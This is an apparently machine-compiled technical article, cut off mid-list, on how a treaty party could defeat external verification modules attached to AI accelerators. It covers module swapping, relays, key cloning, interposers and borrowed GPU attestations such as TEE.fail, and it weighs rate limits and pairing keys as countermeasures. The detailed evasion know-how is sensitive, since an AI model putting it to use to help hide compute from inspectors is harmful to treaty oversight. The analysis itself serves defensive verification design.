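# Module swapping, cloning and relay attacks against external AI chip verification

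## What an external verification module has to prove

An external verification module is a separate device that attaches to an AI accelerator and reports on how the owner uses it, so that states can check each other's compliance with a treaty. An accelerator is a chip built for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 data-centre GPU. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 H100s as the sort of number that developers use for the most advanced models. The module measures what the accelerator does, for instance through the power it draws or the data it exchanges with neighbouring chips, and signs a report. In some designs, the module also issues a permission that the accelerator needs to keep running.

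The verifier, which might be a treaty inspectorate, checks the reports. The accelerators stay with their owner, and the evader is an owner who wants to break the rules undetected. Hardware security has mostly protected the user of a device against outsiders. Here, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, the user may be the attacker, with the device on site and the tools, staff and time to work on it.

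### Why a separate device

Most treaties that researchers have drafted to limit advanced AI rely on controlling hardware, because inspectors can count chips but not algorithms. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight such proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and find that four include verification devices outside the chip. Under Article VII of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty text, owners would have to power off AI hardware whose use the treaty body cannot verify, and checks would continue to ensure that it stays off. A module that the verifier can trust would let permitted work continue.

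Accelerators already contain counters and security processors that could do part of the verification, but a state would have to trust the company that made them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for features built into the chip. Under a treaty between the United States and China, both sides would have this problem, because inspectors would probably face chips designed in both countries. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200 were few while China tried to build its own chip industry (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A separate device avoids some of this problem because it can be small, its design can be public, and both sides can take samples apart before anyone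 installs one.

No one can redesign a chip that is already installed. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, make a rough estimate that adding verification hardware to all leading accelerator designs might take 1 to 4 years. Older chips would then stay useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, which puts the changeover 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer starts. Retrofitting shortens the wait, but Petrie and Aarne note that an attacker may find it easier to decouple a retrofitted part from the accelerator than an integrated one.

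### One challenge and response

Suppose the inspectorate wants to know what accelerator number 4,217 did over the past day. Before installation, the module for this accelerator generated two keys, which are large numbers with a mathematical link between them. The private key stays inside the module. The public key went to the inspectorate, which filed it under the module's number. The exchange then has four steps:

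1. The verifier draws a random number 256 bits long, sends it to the module and notes the time.
2. The module writes a short message containing that random number, its own number, the accelerator's serial number and a reading, say 14 kilowatt-hours since the last challenge.
3. The module computes a signature, a number that depends on every digit of the message and on the private key.
4. The verifier runs a check on the message, the signature and the public key. The check succeeds only if the matching private key signed exactly this message. The verifier also confirms that the random number is the one it sent, and that the answer came back in time.

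The random number prevents an evader from replaying a recorded answer. There are about 10<sup>77</sup> numbers of that length, so even an evader who had stored every past answer would have none that fits the new challenge. The signature makes edited or forged answers detectable. If someone changed the 14 to a 4, for example, the check would fail. The same exchange can carry an attestation, a signed statement of the module's identity and the software it is running, which would reveal whether somebody had replaced that software. O'Gara and colleagues describe both signed measurements for counting how much computing a chip has done and challenges for checking where a chip is.

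### The binding problem

A successful check shows that something with module 4,217's private key computed an answer after the verifier sent the random number. If the key has never left the module, the genuine module computed that answer. The verifier cannot conclude anything more, including whether the module is on accelerator 4,217. It could be on a different accelerator, or on a bench beside an electric heater that draws the expected power.

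The serial number in a signed message does not prove that the module is attached to the chip with that number. The signature protects the message from changes after signing, but it doesn't ensure that the contents were true. If the module reads the serial number through its connector, any device at the other end can supply it, because the number is not secret. If the module stores the number at installation, later messages show only which chip was recorded then.

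The missing assurance is binding, which means that a module's answers concern the accelerator it is supposed to serve. Without binding, a treaty is vulnerable in two ways. An accelerator may run on answers borrowed from a module that belongs elsewhere, or a module may report accurately on the wrong chip while its own accelerator does forbidden work. Some accelerators hold their own keys, which a module could challenge, but this would again require trusting the chip maker.

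### Reporting and authorising

A module that only reports does not stop the accelerator from running. It constrains the owner only because the verifier sends an inspector when a reading is strange or missing. An evader therefore needs reports that arrive on time and show nothing suspicious.

A module that authorises controls the accelerator directly by issuing a signed permission with an expiry. When the permission runs out, the accelerator stops or slows down. O'Gara and colleagues describe a closely related scheme, offline licensing, in which a regulator issues the licences and the chip itself checks them. The chip stores the issuer's public key in memory that nobody can modify, so the owner cannot forge a licence. Each licence has a higher number than the last, so the owner cannot use it twice, and names one device, so the owner cannot share it among chips. Intel On Demand, which requires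 customers to buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip, is a small-scale commercial precedent.

How much it matters whether a module reports or authorises depends on how far the evader will go. O'Gara and colleagues borrow three settings from earlier work on governable chips. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and fear discovery. In a covertly adversarial one, they spend a great deal but still want to avoid discovery. In an openly adversarial one, they do not care who finds out. A reporting module can deter a covert evader. If a state openly removes the modules, reporting raises an alarm, which may be worth having, but the accelerators keep computing. Only authorisation can help in the open case, and only if the accelerator cannot run without the module.

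The condition that the accelerator refuses to run without a valid authorisation is an assumption, because unmodified accelerators run for anyone who supplies power and software.

Making the assumption true involves the chip maker again. Petrie and Aarne think it may be possible to change the firmware, the low-level code inside the chip, so that an existing accelerator needs occasional authorisation. But accelerators generally accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, so the change would need substantial help from the companies whose role the module was meant to reduce. A module could instead sit on the only path by which data enters the accelerator and cut off the flow, which would need less help from the maker. An accelerator that never received a module would still run as before, so authorisation can cover a hidden stock of chips only if the requirement is inside the chips themselves.

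### Two sites and four ways to cheat

A hypothetical state has joined a treaty and declared one data centre, Site A, which holds 10,000 accelerators with one module each. The state has hidden another 1,000 accelerators, without modules, at Site B, 800 km away. All 11,000 accelerators need authorisation to run. The state has physical custody of everything at both sites, can spend heavily, and wants to stay undiscovered.

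A site of this size could plausibly be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find facilities above 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but might miss smaller ones. Site A is at that limit, and site B would draw about a tenth as much power. Ownership records might not reveal site B either. The research institute Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, which leaves 4.5 million untraced, and site B needs only about 1,000. The clusters that train the most advanced models are much larger than that. Whether site B would be a serious violation depends on the treaty's threshold, and Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the computing power needed for dangerous capabilities may fall over time.

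The evader has two possible aims. One is to run site B, whose 1,000 accelerators have no modules and need authorisations from site A. If site A's modules share the extra load evenly, each issues only 10 per cent more authorisations than its own accelerator needs. If the load is concentrated, 1,000 modules each issue enough for two accelerators, and the other 9,000 issue only what their own accelerators need. The other aim is to hide work at site A. The evader already has all the authorisations it needs there, but it lacks readings that would make a forbidden training run look like permitted work.

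Four attacks serve these aims.

In a swapping attack, an evader uses one genuine module for several accelerators in turn. Between challenges, the evader could drive the module to another site or, if the hidden accelerators are in the next room, switch its connection to them.

A relay passes challenges and responses unchanged between a genuine module and an accelerator at another site. The modules stay in their racks at site A, where inspectors expect to find them, and a network link carries their authorisations to accelerators at site B.

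Cloning copies a module's secret key so that other devices can answer as if they were that module. With enough copies, site B could run without any connection to site A.

Interposition means placing a device, called an interposer, on the connection between two components to read, alter or replace what passes between them. At site A, an interposer between an accelerator and its module could feed the module the readings of an idle chip.

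Cloning is the only one of the four attacks that breaks the secrecy of the key. In a swap or a relay, the genuine module signs a fresh challenge as designed, and in an interposition it signs an accurate record of false readings. A longer key or a stronger signature scheme would therefore not help against those three attacks, and would do little against an attacker who copies the whole key.

### What exists today

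The closest thing to a worked-out module is a family of designs called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), set a goal of demonstrating compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) gives a fuller account of a design with two parts. A guarantee processor, ideally open-source so that every party can audit it, sits between the AI chip and the outside world, observes the data passing through and signs claims about it. A secure enclosure surrounds both chips and wipes their secret keys if it detects an attempt to open it. The basic function is verification, but the processor could optionally enforce rules too, for example by blocking the chip unless the owner installs an approved firmware update every three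 months.

FlexHEG's guarantee processor could be part of the accelerator's own silicon or retrofitted as an external module. Only the retrofitted versions matter here. Petrie and Aarne suggest a device in a spare expansion slot, or a replacement for the network card that connects the accelerator to the rest of the cluster.

Hardware has lagged behind the designs. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements, which is a useful component but far from a sealed device that can prove which chip it is measuring. They aimed for readiness for large-scale deployment by 2027. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classifies chip-level metering, including the guarantee-processor design, as "requires R&D", meaning technically plausible but without working prototypes. It cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development by leading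 chip firms and a further 4 years for wide deployment. Baker and colleagues likewise conclude that devices outside the chip will probably remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress.

No state is publicly known to have installed verification modules under a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) presents checks on exported chips, such as asking a buyer at short notice to send some back, as a chance to test mechanisms that a later AI agreement could use. Diplomacy has so far dealt with other matters, such as human involvement in military decisions. Bessent described an understanding between Presidents Trump and Xi on that subject in November 2026, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included it. With no modules in use, nobody has had a serious reason to attack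 one, so the best evidence on how they would fail comes from older devices that answer the same kind of challenge, such as payment cards and car keys.

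## Setting challenge intervals and rate limits against module swapping

Swapping is the cheapest way to run site B because it needs no network link and no stolen key. If each module at site A will authorise any accelerator connected to it, technicians at site B could carry a few modules from one hidden accelerator to the next, or an electronic switch could do this instead.

### How many accelerators one module can cover

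If an authorisation lasts for time T and a module needs time s to serve one accelerator and get to the next, one module can keep T/s accelerators running, rounded down. It has to get round all of them before the first authorisation runs out.

If authorisations last 24 hours and a manual swap takes 5 minutes, one module can cover T/s = 1,440/5 = 288 accelerators. Four modules would keep site B's 1,000 accelerators running, with one technician per module at work around the clock. Site A would have four accelerators without modules, which neighbouring modules could cover in the same way. If authorisations last 60 seconds and a switch takes 1 second, one module covers 60 accelerators and site B needs 17 modules.

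| Authorisation lasts | One module covers, by hand (5 min) | One module covers, by switch (1 s) | Modules for site B, by hand | Modules for site B, by switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 288 | 86,400 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 hour | 12 | 3,600 | 84 | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 2 | 600 | 500 | 2 |
| 60 seconds | 1 | 60 | 1,000 | 17 |

Shorter lifetimes make manual swapping impractical. With a one-hour lifetime, the evader needs 84 technicians swapping modules at any given time, day and night. Below ten minutes, a technician cannot service a second accelerator and return to the first in time.

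Short authorisation lifetimes do not defeat switches. Stopping a 1-second switch would require a lifetime under 2 seconds, and a good switch is much faster. If the module needs 10 milliseconds to sign an authorisation and the switch adds almost no delay, one module can keep 6,000 accelerators authorised with a 60-second lifetime. To prevent sharing, the designer would have to renew every accelerator's authorisation more than fifty times a second, and any brief interruption would then stop honest work.

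### Capping what a module issues

A rate limit works against switches because it doesn't depend on s. The module counts its authorisations and issues no more than k in each interval of length T, so it can keep at most k accelerators running, however fast the switch is.

With k set to 1, site A's 10,000 modules can keep at most 10,000 accelerators running. The evader could still turn off 1,000 accelerators at site A and run 1,000 at site B instead, because the cap limits how many accelerators run but not which ones. Tying each module to a particular accelerator requires per-pair keys, which are secrets shared by only that module and that accelerator. The cap also fails if the evader copies a module's key, because the module cannot count signatures made with the copy.

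In practice k has to be above 1, because honest accelerators sometimes need a second authorisation before the first expires, for example after a reboot. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of small licence-checking circuits inside each chip, each with a usage allowance that returns to zero whenever the chip powers on, so a reboot wastes whatever was left. Maintenance causes more reboots, and some authorisations also get lost on the way to the accelerator.

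An evader can also use each extra authorisation. If k is 2 with a 24-hour interval, 10,000 modules can issue 20,000 authorisations a day, and site A needs only about half of them. The evader could use the other half to run a hidden fleet as large as the declared one.

To reduce this slack, a designer can have the module resend the same signed answer when a message is lost, without counting it again, since that answer works only for the request that prompted it. The accelerator could also keep its remaining allowance through a reboot, although Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, notes that this needs rewritable memory that the owner cannot write to.

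The module can also apply the cap over a longer period. Suppose it may issue 33 daily authorisations in any 30 days, which allows for three reboots. The 10,000 modules then have 30,000 spare authorisations every 30 days, enough for all 1,000 hidden accelerators at site B. Allowing the same three reboots over 90 days cuts the number of hidden accelerators they can cover to 333, but an honest accelerator that crashes four times in a quarter would need an exception from the verifier.

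The verifier can also monitor how much of the allowance the fleet uses. If honest accelerators reboot once a month on average and independently of each other, site A's modules should issue about 10,000 extra authorisations a month, give or take 100. Another 500 would stand out, and would be enough for only 17 hidden accelerators. But reboots are not independent, because one power cut can restart a whole hall. An evader who inflates the count from the first day also gives the verifier a false baseline.

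### Clocks, counters and an intact module

The cap holds only if the module measures intervals correctly. If the owner makes the module's clock run 10 per cent fast, the module issues 10 per cent more authorisations than it should, which across site A is again enough for 1,000 accelerators. Setting the clock forward by a day releases another day's quota at once. Slowing the accelerator's clock also helps the evader, because at half speed every authorisation lasts twice as long.

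O'Gara and colleagues warn that an owner might change a clock's speed through its surroundings or its power supply. They suggest constantly calibrating the clock for temperature and pressure, and possibly deleting the module's keys if the sensor readings are odd. The verifier can also send the module a signed time every day. A clock running 10 per cent fast would gain 2.4 hours in a day. If the module stops issuing when the difference exceeds a minute, the evader can gain at most about 0.07 per cent, or seven accelerators across site A. Delaying the verifier's message doesn't help the evader, because an old time holds the module back.

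The accelerator can avoid the slow-clock problem by measuring work instead of time. Petrie's 2024 design counts clock cycles, the ticks that drive a chip's arithmetic, and his example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> of them. At 1.5 billion cycles a second, the licence lasts 7.7 days. An owner who slows this clock also slows the computation, and so gets no extra work from the licence. To get more, the owner would have to tamper with the meter, and Petrie suggests comparing several meters to make that harder.

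A module also needs a counter that only goes up and keeps its value without power. Otherwise the owner could pull the plug and start the count again. Designers have two main ways to build one:

- **Fuses.** The chip permanently alters one tiny element for each count, so nobody can turn the counter back. Petrie calculates that 2,000 such bits would cover daily licences for five years. At one authorisation a minute, five years would take 2.6 million.
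- **Flash memory.** It can hold much larger numbers, but it wears out with frequent writing. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the count at intervals, perhaps hourly, with a capacitor that supplies enough power for a last save when the electricity fails.

If the capacitor fails or the owner disables it, a module with a 60-second interval and a k of 2 could lose count of up to 120 authorisations at each power cut. Adding a full hour's quota to the count at every start would close this gap, and the owner would then lose authorisations by cutting the power.

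For short intervals, a simpler method needs no permanent memory. The module waits 30 seconds after every authorisation and after every start, so it can never issue more than two authorisations in 60 seconds. An honest accelerator may therefore have to wait up to 30 seconds after a reboot. With a 24-hour interval, the equivalent wait would be 12 hours, which no operator would accept.

None of this helps if the evader can alter the module. Petrie and Aarne describe voltage glitching, in which an attacker disturbs a chip's power supply at the exact moment of a security check so that the check wrongly passes. The usual defence is to repeat the check several times. Petrie's off-switch is also harder to attack because an attacker would have to defeat thousands of circuits on every chip. But a module has only one cap, and with 60-second authorisations and the 10-millisecond switch, removing the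 cap from one of the 10,000 modules could be enough to run all of site B.

### Replaying old authorisations

The owner can record every authorisation that passes between module and accelerator. If an accelerator accepted the same one repeatedly, a single recording would keep it running indefinitely, whatever the values of T and k.

Numbering the licences, as in the offline licensing scheme, prevents this only if the chip reliably keeps the highest number it has used. Petrie points out that an owner who can write to the chip's memory can copy its contents, use a licence, and then restore the old contents. Signing the record doesn't help, because the old record has a valid signature too. Fuses would solve the problem, but he guesses that an existing chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits. At one licence a week, a hundred bits would last less than two years.

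Alternatively, the accelerator can generate a fresh random number, as in Petrie's off-switch design, so it needs no record of past licences. The verifier already uses the same defence against recorded answers.

This makes the random number generator a target. If the owner can force it to repeat a number, the old authorisation works again. Worse, if 1,000 accelerators produce the same number at the same moment, one authorisation can work on all of them and counts only once against the cap. Petrie proposes combining several sources of randomness and including some circuits that use a counter instead. Putting the accelerator's identity in the authorisation also prevents this sharing, if the owner cannot change that identity.

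### Spare modules

A module may outlast the accelerator it came with. If 5 per cent of site A's accelerators fail each year, the owner collects 500 spare modules a year, and in two years has enough for site B even with k at 1. Retirement would release far more, about 3,300 modules a year from a fleet of 10,000 if AI accelerators last around three years, as O'Gara and colleagues assume.

The owner should have to hand in the module whenever an accelerator leaves service. Because an owner could falsely claim that a fire destroyed the module, its authority should also expire, say every 30 days, unless the verifier renews it. The verifier can then cut off any module reported lost. However, if the owner doesn't report that an accelerator has failed, its module could stay beside it at site A and keep authorising another accelerator at site B. Only the module's readings or an inspection would reveal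 the substitution.

Module failures need the same care. If the owner can get a replacement by reporting a fault, a working module becomes a spare.

Shared modules raise a similar problem. Petrie and Aarne consider enclosures that hold several accelerators, including extras so that the system keeps working after a few fail. A module serving eight accelerators needs a cap of at least eight, and each failed accelerator frees an authorisation that the evader could use elsewhere.

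### Outages and grace periods

Petrie recommends that licences last for days, so that an operator that loses its connection to the issuer has time to restore it or to send the messages by satellite or on a physical storage device. If a module is in the same rack as its accelerator, the module's own authority and the authorisations it gives the accelerator can have different lifetimes. The module's authority comes from the verifier, so it has to outlast a network outage and can last for weeks. The accelerator's authorisations cross only a short cable, so they can last only a minute. However, if the verifier withdraws a module's authority because of a violation, the module may keep working until the current period of that authority ends.

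A grace period G on the accelerator would keep a faulty module from stopping work immediately, but it is dangerous because it extends the real lifetime of an authorisation from T to T + G. With a 60-second authorisation and 24 hours of grace, a technician with one module can again cover 288 accelerators by hand. The cap also weakens, because a module that may issue one authorisation a minute can issue 1,440 a day, and each hidden accelerator needs only one a day. The designer must therefore set the cap for the whole of T + G, or allow each accelerator only a few grace periods a year and count them in memory that the owner cannot reset.

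### Stopping honest operators

A mechanism that can stop an evader's accelerators can also stop an honest operator's. With a 60-second lifetime, site A needs 14.4 million renewals a day. If one in a million fails, about 14 accelerators stop every day, and a large training run may have to pause each time because its accelerators work in step. Starting each renewal halfway through the lifetime leaves time to retry after a lost message, but doesn't help if a module is broken.

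Malicious software on a server could also exploit the cap by requesting authorisations until the module reaches its limit. The accelerator would then stop when it next needed one. The module should therefore accept requests only from an accelerator that can prove its identity.

A softer penalty reduces the harm from errors. Ansari describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND in which an accelerator without a valid licence falls to 1 per cent of its performance. Without valid licences, Site B's 1,000 accelerators would do the work of ten.

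The verifier could also abuse the system. Under the regime in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), authorities could refuse to renew a chip's computing budget to halt dangerous development after the hardware is installed. A state might fear that a rival would use this power against it. Ansari considers this political objection the main obstacle to remote disablement, and notes that proposals to share the power among several governments lack detailed designs. These proposals also don't specify what happens when one government does not respond. If every signatory must approve each renewal, a single government could shut down site A by not responding.

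### Sessions that end on disconnection

Many of these difficulties arise because an authorisation stays valid after the module is removed. A continuous session avoids this. When the accelerator starts, it and the module agree on a temporary key, and the module then sends a message using that key every 100 milliseconds. If the accelerator receives no valid message for one second, it stops.

The module keeps only one session open at a time. When a switch connects it to a second accelerator, the module discards the first session's key, and the first accelerator stops within a second. Switching back requires a new session, and a 30-second wait before each new session makes rapid switching useless. The module needs no permanent counter, because a power cut also destroys the session key. It also needs no allowance for reboots, because a restarted accelerator opens a new session and the old one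 ends, so an evader can no longer exploit the slack that k allowed.

| | Periodic authorisation | Continuous session |
|---|---|---|
| After the module leaves | Accelerator runs until expiry | Accelerator stops within a second |
| Allowance for reboots | Needed, and open to abuse | Not needed |
| What the module must keep through a power cut | A count, unless the interval is short | Nothing |
| Effect of a brief fault in the link | Usually none | Accelerator stops |

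The last row shows the main drawback. A loose connector or a module restart would stop an honest accelerator at once, and a backup module for each accelerator would double the number of modules the evader holds. Sessions also require the accelerator to check messages many times a second and stop promptly, which existing accelerators do not do for an outside device.

One retrofit that Petrie and Aarne suggest, a module built into the network card, achieves part of the effect without relying on the accelerator. Moving the card cuts the accelerator off from the rest of the cluster. But the owner could put an ordinary card in its place unless something makes the accelerator reject the replacement.

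Sessions also help with modules that only report. A cap does nothing there, because the evader wants a harmless reading, not extra authorisations, and could connect a hundred modules to one idle accelerator. If the module includes a count of its disconnections in its signed reports, the verifier can compare this count with the maintenance records. The count would not reveal a switch that the owner fitted before the module's first session. A session can also run when the module is far away, because its messages can cross 800 km of optical fibre and back in about 8 milliseconds, well inside the one-second limit.

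## Pairing each module with one accelerator by cryptographic keys

Pairing restricts a module to one accelerator, which a rate limit does not do. The two set up a key unique to the pair, and the module then reports on or authorises only that accelerator.

### How a pair forms

Each device begins with its own private key, called an identity key, and the matching public key. Pairing has four steps:

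1. Each device sends the other a random number and checks the signature that comes back.
2. The devices derive a shared secret. They exchange two numbers over the cable, and each combines the number it received with one it kept private.
3. Every later message carries a tag, a short number that the sender computes from the message, a counter and the shared secret. The receiver repeats the computation and discards the message if the tags differ.
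4. The verifier enters the two public keys in a registry as a pair and signs a certificate naming both, which the module stores.

Small numbers show how the second step works. The numbers 23 and 5 are public. The module secretly picks 6, computes 5<sup>6</sup>, divides it by 23 and sends the remainder, 8. The accelerator secretly picks 15 and sends the remainder of 5<sup>15</sup>, which is 19. The module computes the remainder of 19<sup>6</sup>, the accelerator computes the remainder of 8<sup>15</sup>, and both get 2. An eavesdropper has seen 8 and 19 but neither private number. Anyone could crack this example by trying every possibility, so real devices use far larger numbers.

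If the devices did nothing beyond this exchange, an interposer could agree one secret with the module and another with the accelerator, then read or change everything that passed between them. To prevent this, each device signs both exchanged numbers with its identity key, and the interposer cannot forge those signatures.

Without the registry, a module could pair with any genuine accelerator, including one at site B. The verifier also uses the registry to check that no key appears in two pairs.

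Pairing stops swapping because each module works only with the accelerator that can sign with its registered key. Without pairing, one module and a fast switch could keep 6,000 accelerators running. Pairing also prevents an evader from turning off 1,000 accelerators at site A and running 1,000 unregistered ones at site B. A relay still works because it carries the paired messages unchanged, so a registered accelerator could run at site B while its module stays at site A. Pairing also doesn't ensure that the module's readings are correct, since a power sensor can be on the wrong cable.

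### One key per pair, per sender or per fleet

A single secret key shared by all 10,000 modules and accelerators would be the simplest to manage, but an evader who extracted it from any one device could then write valid authorisations for every accelerator at both sites. If each pair had its own key, extracting a key from one device would let the evader write authorisations for only one accelerator.

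FlexHEG, the family of module designs introduced earlier, uses a third scheme, with one key for each sender, to protect traffic between accelerators in a cluster. Petrie and Aarne call the procedure encrypted cluster formation. The owner first declares which devices will send data to which. Each guarantee processor then gets its recipients' public keys, either from an external governance system, which also approves the connections, or from a locally stored table. It generates a random session key and sends each recipient a copy encrypted with that recipient's public key. It then encrypts all its outgoing data with the session key.

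Petrie and Aarne chose this scheme because AI workloads often send the same data to many accelerators. With per-pair keys, a processor would have to encrypt the data again for each recipient. They also state the weakness. A compromised node holds the session keys of every node that sends to it, so an attacker can read those senders' transmissions and forge new ones in their names. In a cluster of 10,000 nodes that all communicate with each other, the three schemes compare as follows:

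| Scheme | Keys in the cluster | What one compromised node exposes |
|---|---|---|
| One key for the fleet | 1 | All traffic |
| One key per sender | 10,000 | All traffic from every node that sends to it, here the whole cluster |
| One key per pair | 49,995,000 | Only its own traffic |

When every node communicates with every other, a key per sender is no safer than a fleet key, because a compromised node holds every sender's key. Per-sender keys are safer if each node exchanges data with only a few neighbours. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each sender occasionally sign a summary of its past transmissions with its private key, which the compromised node does not have. This would expose forgeries after the fact, but the attacker could still read the data.

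A module and its accelerator don't need this compromise. They exchange short messages with one partner, so a separate key for each pair adds almost no overhead. A module that serves eight accelerators in one enclosure should hold a different key for each, because if they shared one, an evader who broke into one accelerator could authorise the other seven.

Petrie and Aarne also warn that AES-GCM, the encryption method they propose, needs a different number for each message sent with the same key. Even one repeat could let an attacker work out secret key material. A module that lost its counter in a power cut might repeat a number, so it should agree on a new session key every time it starts.

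### Where the accelerator's key comes from

The module's designer can give the module an identity key, but an accelerator that is already installed can sign only with a key it already has. Nvidia has built one into its data-centre GPUs since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The key is part of confidential computing, a feature that lets customers run work on someone else's machines without the operator being able to read it. Nvidia has published few details, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) uses patents, open-source drivers and intercepted traffic to piece together how the feature works.

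During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique device identity key into fuses on each chip. The GPU derives a second key, the attestation key, from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware, so altered firmware would produce a different attestation key. The device identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key. Nvidia signs a certificate for the device identity key, and two more certificates connect that one to Nvidia's root certificate, forming a chain of five.

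*EnclaveX* (2026) describes the usual exchange of a random number and a signed report, after which the software compares the report's measurements with Nvidia's published reference values.

When confidential computing is on, these GPUs can also derive a shared secret through a handshake between the driver and a processor inside the GPU. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys that an H100 and its driver derive from this secret. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a separate secure session for each GPU in a newer eight-GPU server. So commercial accelerators already use something close to per-pair keys, but each GPU is paired with a CPU, and only for a session.

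Replacing the CPU with a verification module would take work. *C8s* (2026) explains that a GPU in confidential computing mode has to work with a CPU that also supports confidential computing, and that the CPU anchors the trust. Software outside the GPU checks the GPU, but the GPU doesn't check in return. That is enough for a module that only reports. For authorisation, the GPU would also have to check the module's identity and stop working if the module is absent, which would probably require new firmware from Nvidia. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a module could take measurements by reading an accelerator's memory directly, but note that confidential computing currently blocks other devices from doing so.

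The feature also slows some work down. Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of 1 to 3 per cent for well-configured inference (running a trained model) and 10 to 13 per cent for training on eight GPUs. They attribute the training slowdown entirely to encrypting traffic between GPUs. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers would accept a cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent in typical cases, 5 per cent if regulations required it, and 20 per cent with high-level political support. A module that only signs short messages would avoid most of the slowdown if Nvidia let the GPU use its identity key without encrypting everything else.

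### Trusting the manufacturer's signature

Nvidia puts the identity key in the chip, signs the key's certificate, runs the service that lists withdrawn certificates and publishes the reference measurements. A manufacturer that wanted to cheat, or whose government forced it to, could sign a certificate for a key held in an ordinary computer, and software on that computer could then pass as a GPU.

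The verifier can reduce its dependence on the manufacturer by having an inspector at site A connect directly to each accelerator, challenge it and record its public key. The verifier then knows which key belongs to which chip without a certificate, and it can keep its own list of withdrawn keys. But the inspector cannot tell whether the manufacturer kept a copy of the private key, and a copy would let another device impersonate that accelerator.

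Petrie and Aarne propose that every party monitoring the manufacture of flexHEG devices publish its own table of public keys, so that outsiders can compare the tables. This could work for modules, whose manufacture the parties can monitor from the start, but it comes too late for accelerators already in service.

A module could also identify a GPU without a key built in by the manufacturer. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses small timing differences between GPUs as a fingerprint, which requires no special hardware. A module could use this fingerprint to notice that someone had replaced its accelerator. But the fingerprint is only a measurement, and pairing needs a secret that the accelerator can sign with. An evader with physical custody could also record the timings and try to imitate them.

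### How TEE.fail borrowed a GPU's attestation

In October 2025, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, showed that software could pass Nvidia's checks with an attestation from a GPU in another computer. The attack targeted trusted execution environments, protected areas in Intel and AMD server processors that encrypt a program's memory so that the machine's operator cannot read it.

The attack needs physical access to the machine, control of its operating system, and an interposer between the processor and its memory. An earlier estimate put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with secondhand parts and simple tools. These processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address to the same value, so by watching the encrypted values while an Intel processor computed a signature, they recovered the key that the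 processor uses to certify its attestation keys.

The machine was fully up to date according to Intel's own status check. With the key, the researchers could sign attestations describing a protected machine when no protection was running. They also extracted signing keys from a protected program on AMD's Zen 5 processors, despite a newer feature meant to hide encrypted memory from the operator. The master key shared by all validators on Secret, a blockchain network, is a real example of a fleet key. The researchers extracted a private key from one node and used it to obtain the master key for the whole network.

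Because Nvidia's GPU attestation relies on the CPU, the stolen Intel key undermined it too. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran two applications without any protection while passing Nvidia's checks. They didn't need to extract a key from the GPU.

The attack followed two others on older Intel processors. One of them, WireTap, disclosed a month earlier, extracted a signing key in under 45 minutes with equipment costing under $1,000, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. In its response, *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 among the platforms vulnerable to the newer attack, and repeats that the technology is not meant to stop such physical attacks. AMD says the same in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through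 DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no fix. A cloud customer might accept that exclusion, but an evader under a treaty has physical custody of every machine and so could attempt these attacks.

Two valid attestations can come from two different machines. If a verifier asks module 4,217 and then its accelerator for attestations, and both pass, the verifier has learned only that a genuine module and a genuine accelerator exist somewhere. Sending both the same random number doesn't help, because the evader can forward it to both machines.

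The module and the accelerator should each answer with a signed message that includes the other's public key and the same value derived from their shared secret. A genuine module and a genuine accelerator that never paired with each other cannot produce matching answers.

*PRA-TLS* (2026) solves the related problem of checking that two programs are on the same processor. The processor gives both programs the same key, which no other machine can derive. One program encrypts a random number and the other tries to decrypt it, which fails if they are on different machines. A module and an accelerator are separate chips that don't share a key from the factory, so they must create one by pairing.

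### Data Center Execution Assurance

In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) developed Data Center Execution Assurance, a defence against mixed attestations. It is meant to assure customers that their protected program is running in a real cloud data centre, not on a machine where someone could attach an interposer.

The design combines evidence from Intel's hardware and a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in the server. Intel's hardware attests to the program, and the TPM attests to the software the server loaded at startup. The cloud provider certifies the TPM, which shows that the server belongs to the provider.

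Without a link between the two, an attacker could run the program on a machine at home and forward every request for TPM evidence to an honest server in the cloud. Rezabek and colleagues call this a mix-and-match proxy attack. Their defence has four steps:

1. The server measures its software as it starts, and the TPM records the measurements.
2. The server creates a signing key that works only while those measurements match the approved software.
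3. The protected program puts a fingerprint of the matching public key into its own Intel attestation.
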